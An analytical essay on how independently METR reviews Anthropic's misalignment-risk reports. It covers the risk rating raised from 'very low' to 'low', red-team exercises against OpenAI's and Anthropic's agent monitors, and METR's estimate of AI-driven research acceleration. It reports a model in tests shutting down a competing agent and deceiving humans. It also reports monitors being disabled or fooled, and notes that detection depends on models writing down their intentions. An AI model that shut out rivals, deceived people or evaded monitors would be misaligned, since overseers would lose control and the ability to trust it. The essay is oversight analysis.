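A "very low" risk verdict is hard to test by waiting, just as a clean accident record proves little. But developers and evaluators can revise their estimates long before a disaster. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". A Japanese trade article, ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, attributes the change to what Anthropic saw in controlled tests, including a model that shut down a competing agent. METR reviewed the part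 of Anthropic's new report on misaligned behaviour in October and, according to thezvi's heading, questioned the method and affirmed that the risk was low.

METR has therefore agreed with Anthropic's rating in at least four reviews, including the one in which Anthropic had changed it. Two honest parties looking at the same evidence would often agree, but so would a reviewer who started from the company's rating and asked only whether the objections were serious enough to change it. METR's categories encourage the second approach. It defined a "critical" issue as one severe enough to make it significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion, and it didn't use that label in either sabotage review. If METR wrote down its own estimate before reading the company's, comparing the two would show which explanation is right.

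### Few outside verdicts to compare

The most useful comparison would be between METR's verdict on a model and that of a tester from outside this community, but too little is public to make it. Anthropic published two reviews of its October 2025 report, one by its own staff and one by METR. The American government's testing centre could in principle provide another view, but the administration has stopped it from publishing.

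METR's evaluations of models from companies it doesn't know are of little use for detecting favouritism. Of the 15 model evaluations on its list, 12 were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, without the companies' involvement, and measured what the models could do. METR had no assurances from DeepSeek to judge, so nobody can compare how it treats a stranger's assurances with how it treats Anthropic's.

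Insiders who don't share the evaluators' fear of human extinction have occasionally judged the same companies. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for its major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and wrote that the companies were not being "nearly careful enough". *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, describes him as not that worried about extinction. If that is accurate, fear of extinction can't explain his verdict, which is harsher than anything in METR's reviews. But he was judging how a company behaves, while METR was mostly judging how dangerous a particular model was, and a company can be careless even when its model is harmless.

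### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI made promises about embedded evaluators in September 2026. METR has since reported on work inside both companies, but it isn't clear that any of this work was the kind they promised.

The arrangement closest in time to the pledge was an investigation of the four Anthropic break-ins. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article that objects to METR's links with effective altruism, reports that the investigation was to last eight weeks and that Anthropic allowed for an extension. Eight weeks would have ended in early November. METR's list of updates, which runs to 5 November, includes no findings from the investigation, though the list omits some of METR's longer reports.

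In October an employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that they had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour and had found several new weaknesses. In March a METR employee had done the same at Anthropic, playing a rogue AI, and had disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort.

METR added, in Anthropic's favour, that the monitors would have caught its employee almost immediately if they had also been reading the employee's notes. A current model has to think in notes that monitors can read, so METR thought it would find it very hard to do the same. This seems fair for the models of the time, but it depends on models writing down their bad intentions, and METR had warned in October 2025 that a model might not.

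The most ambitious project was METR's study, from 12 August to 29 October, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that this work began well before the pledge and was separate from it. He did not name the embedded evaluators or describe their terms. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the study is also separate from the investigation of the break-ins.

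METR examined data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. It estimated that improvement on well-specified tasks is now about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

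In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. An evaluator looking for alarming material could have led with this figure, the most dramatic one, but METR called it very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company. METR also warned that its own index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

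METR still estimated a somewhat higher acceleration than Anthropic, which had published a figure of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR got 1.9 on a similar index because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against that policy.

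METR has been more willing to reach a worrying conclusion when it made its own estimate, as it did here and in the Frontier Risk Report, than when it reviewed Anthropic's. Two estimates and four reviews, covering different questions and models, are not enough to show that the type of work causes the difference.

The result also surprised people who worry about AI. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR's estimate is right, these insiders were too calm, as climate scientists were about the ice sheets.

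Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove private information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's text, includes the terms, which also let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment much more than it should. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team disagreed about some of the evidence.

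McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions. The details were commercially sensitive, and publishing them could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR worries about. The second reason is another appeal to a shared fear as grounds for leniency, this time on disclosure. It may be correct, and METR would find it hard to reject because METR fears the same acceleration. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and either reason would justify hiding exactly the same facts. An evaluator who didn't share the fear would at least have had to ask which reason had led to the redactions.
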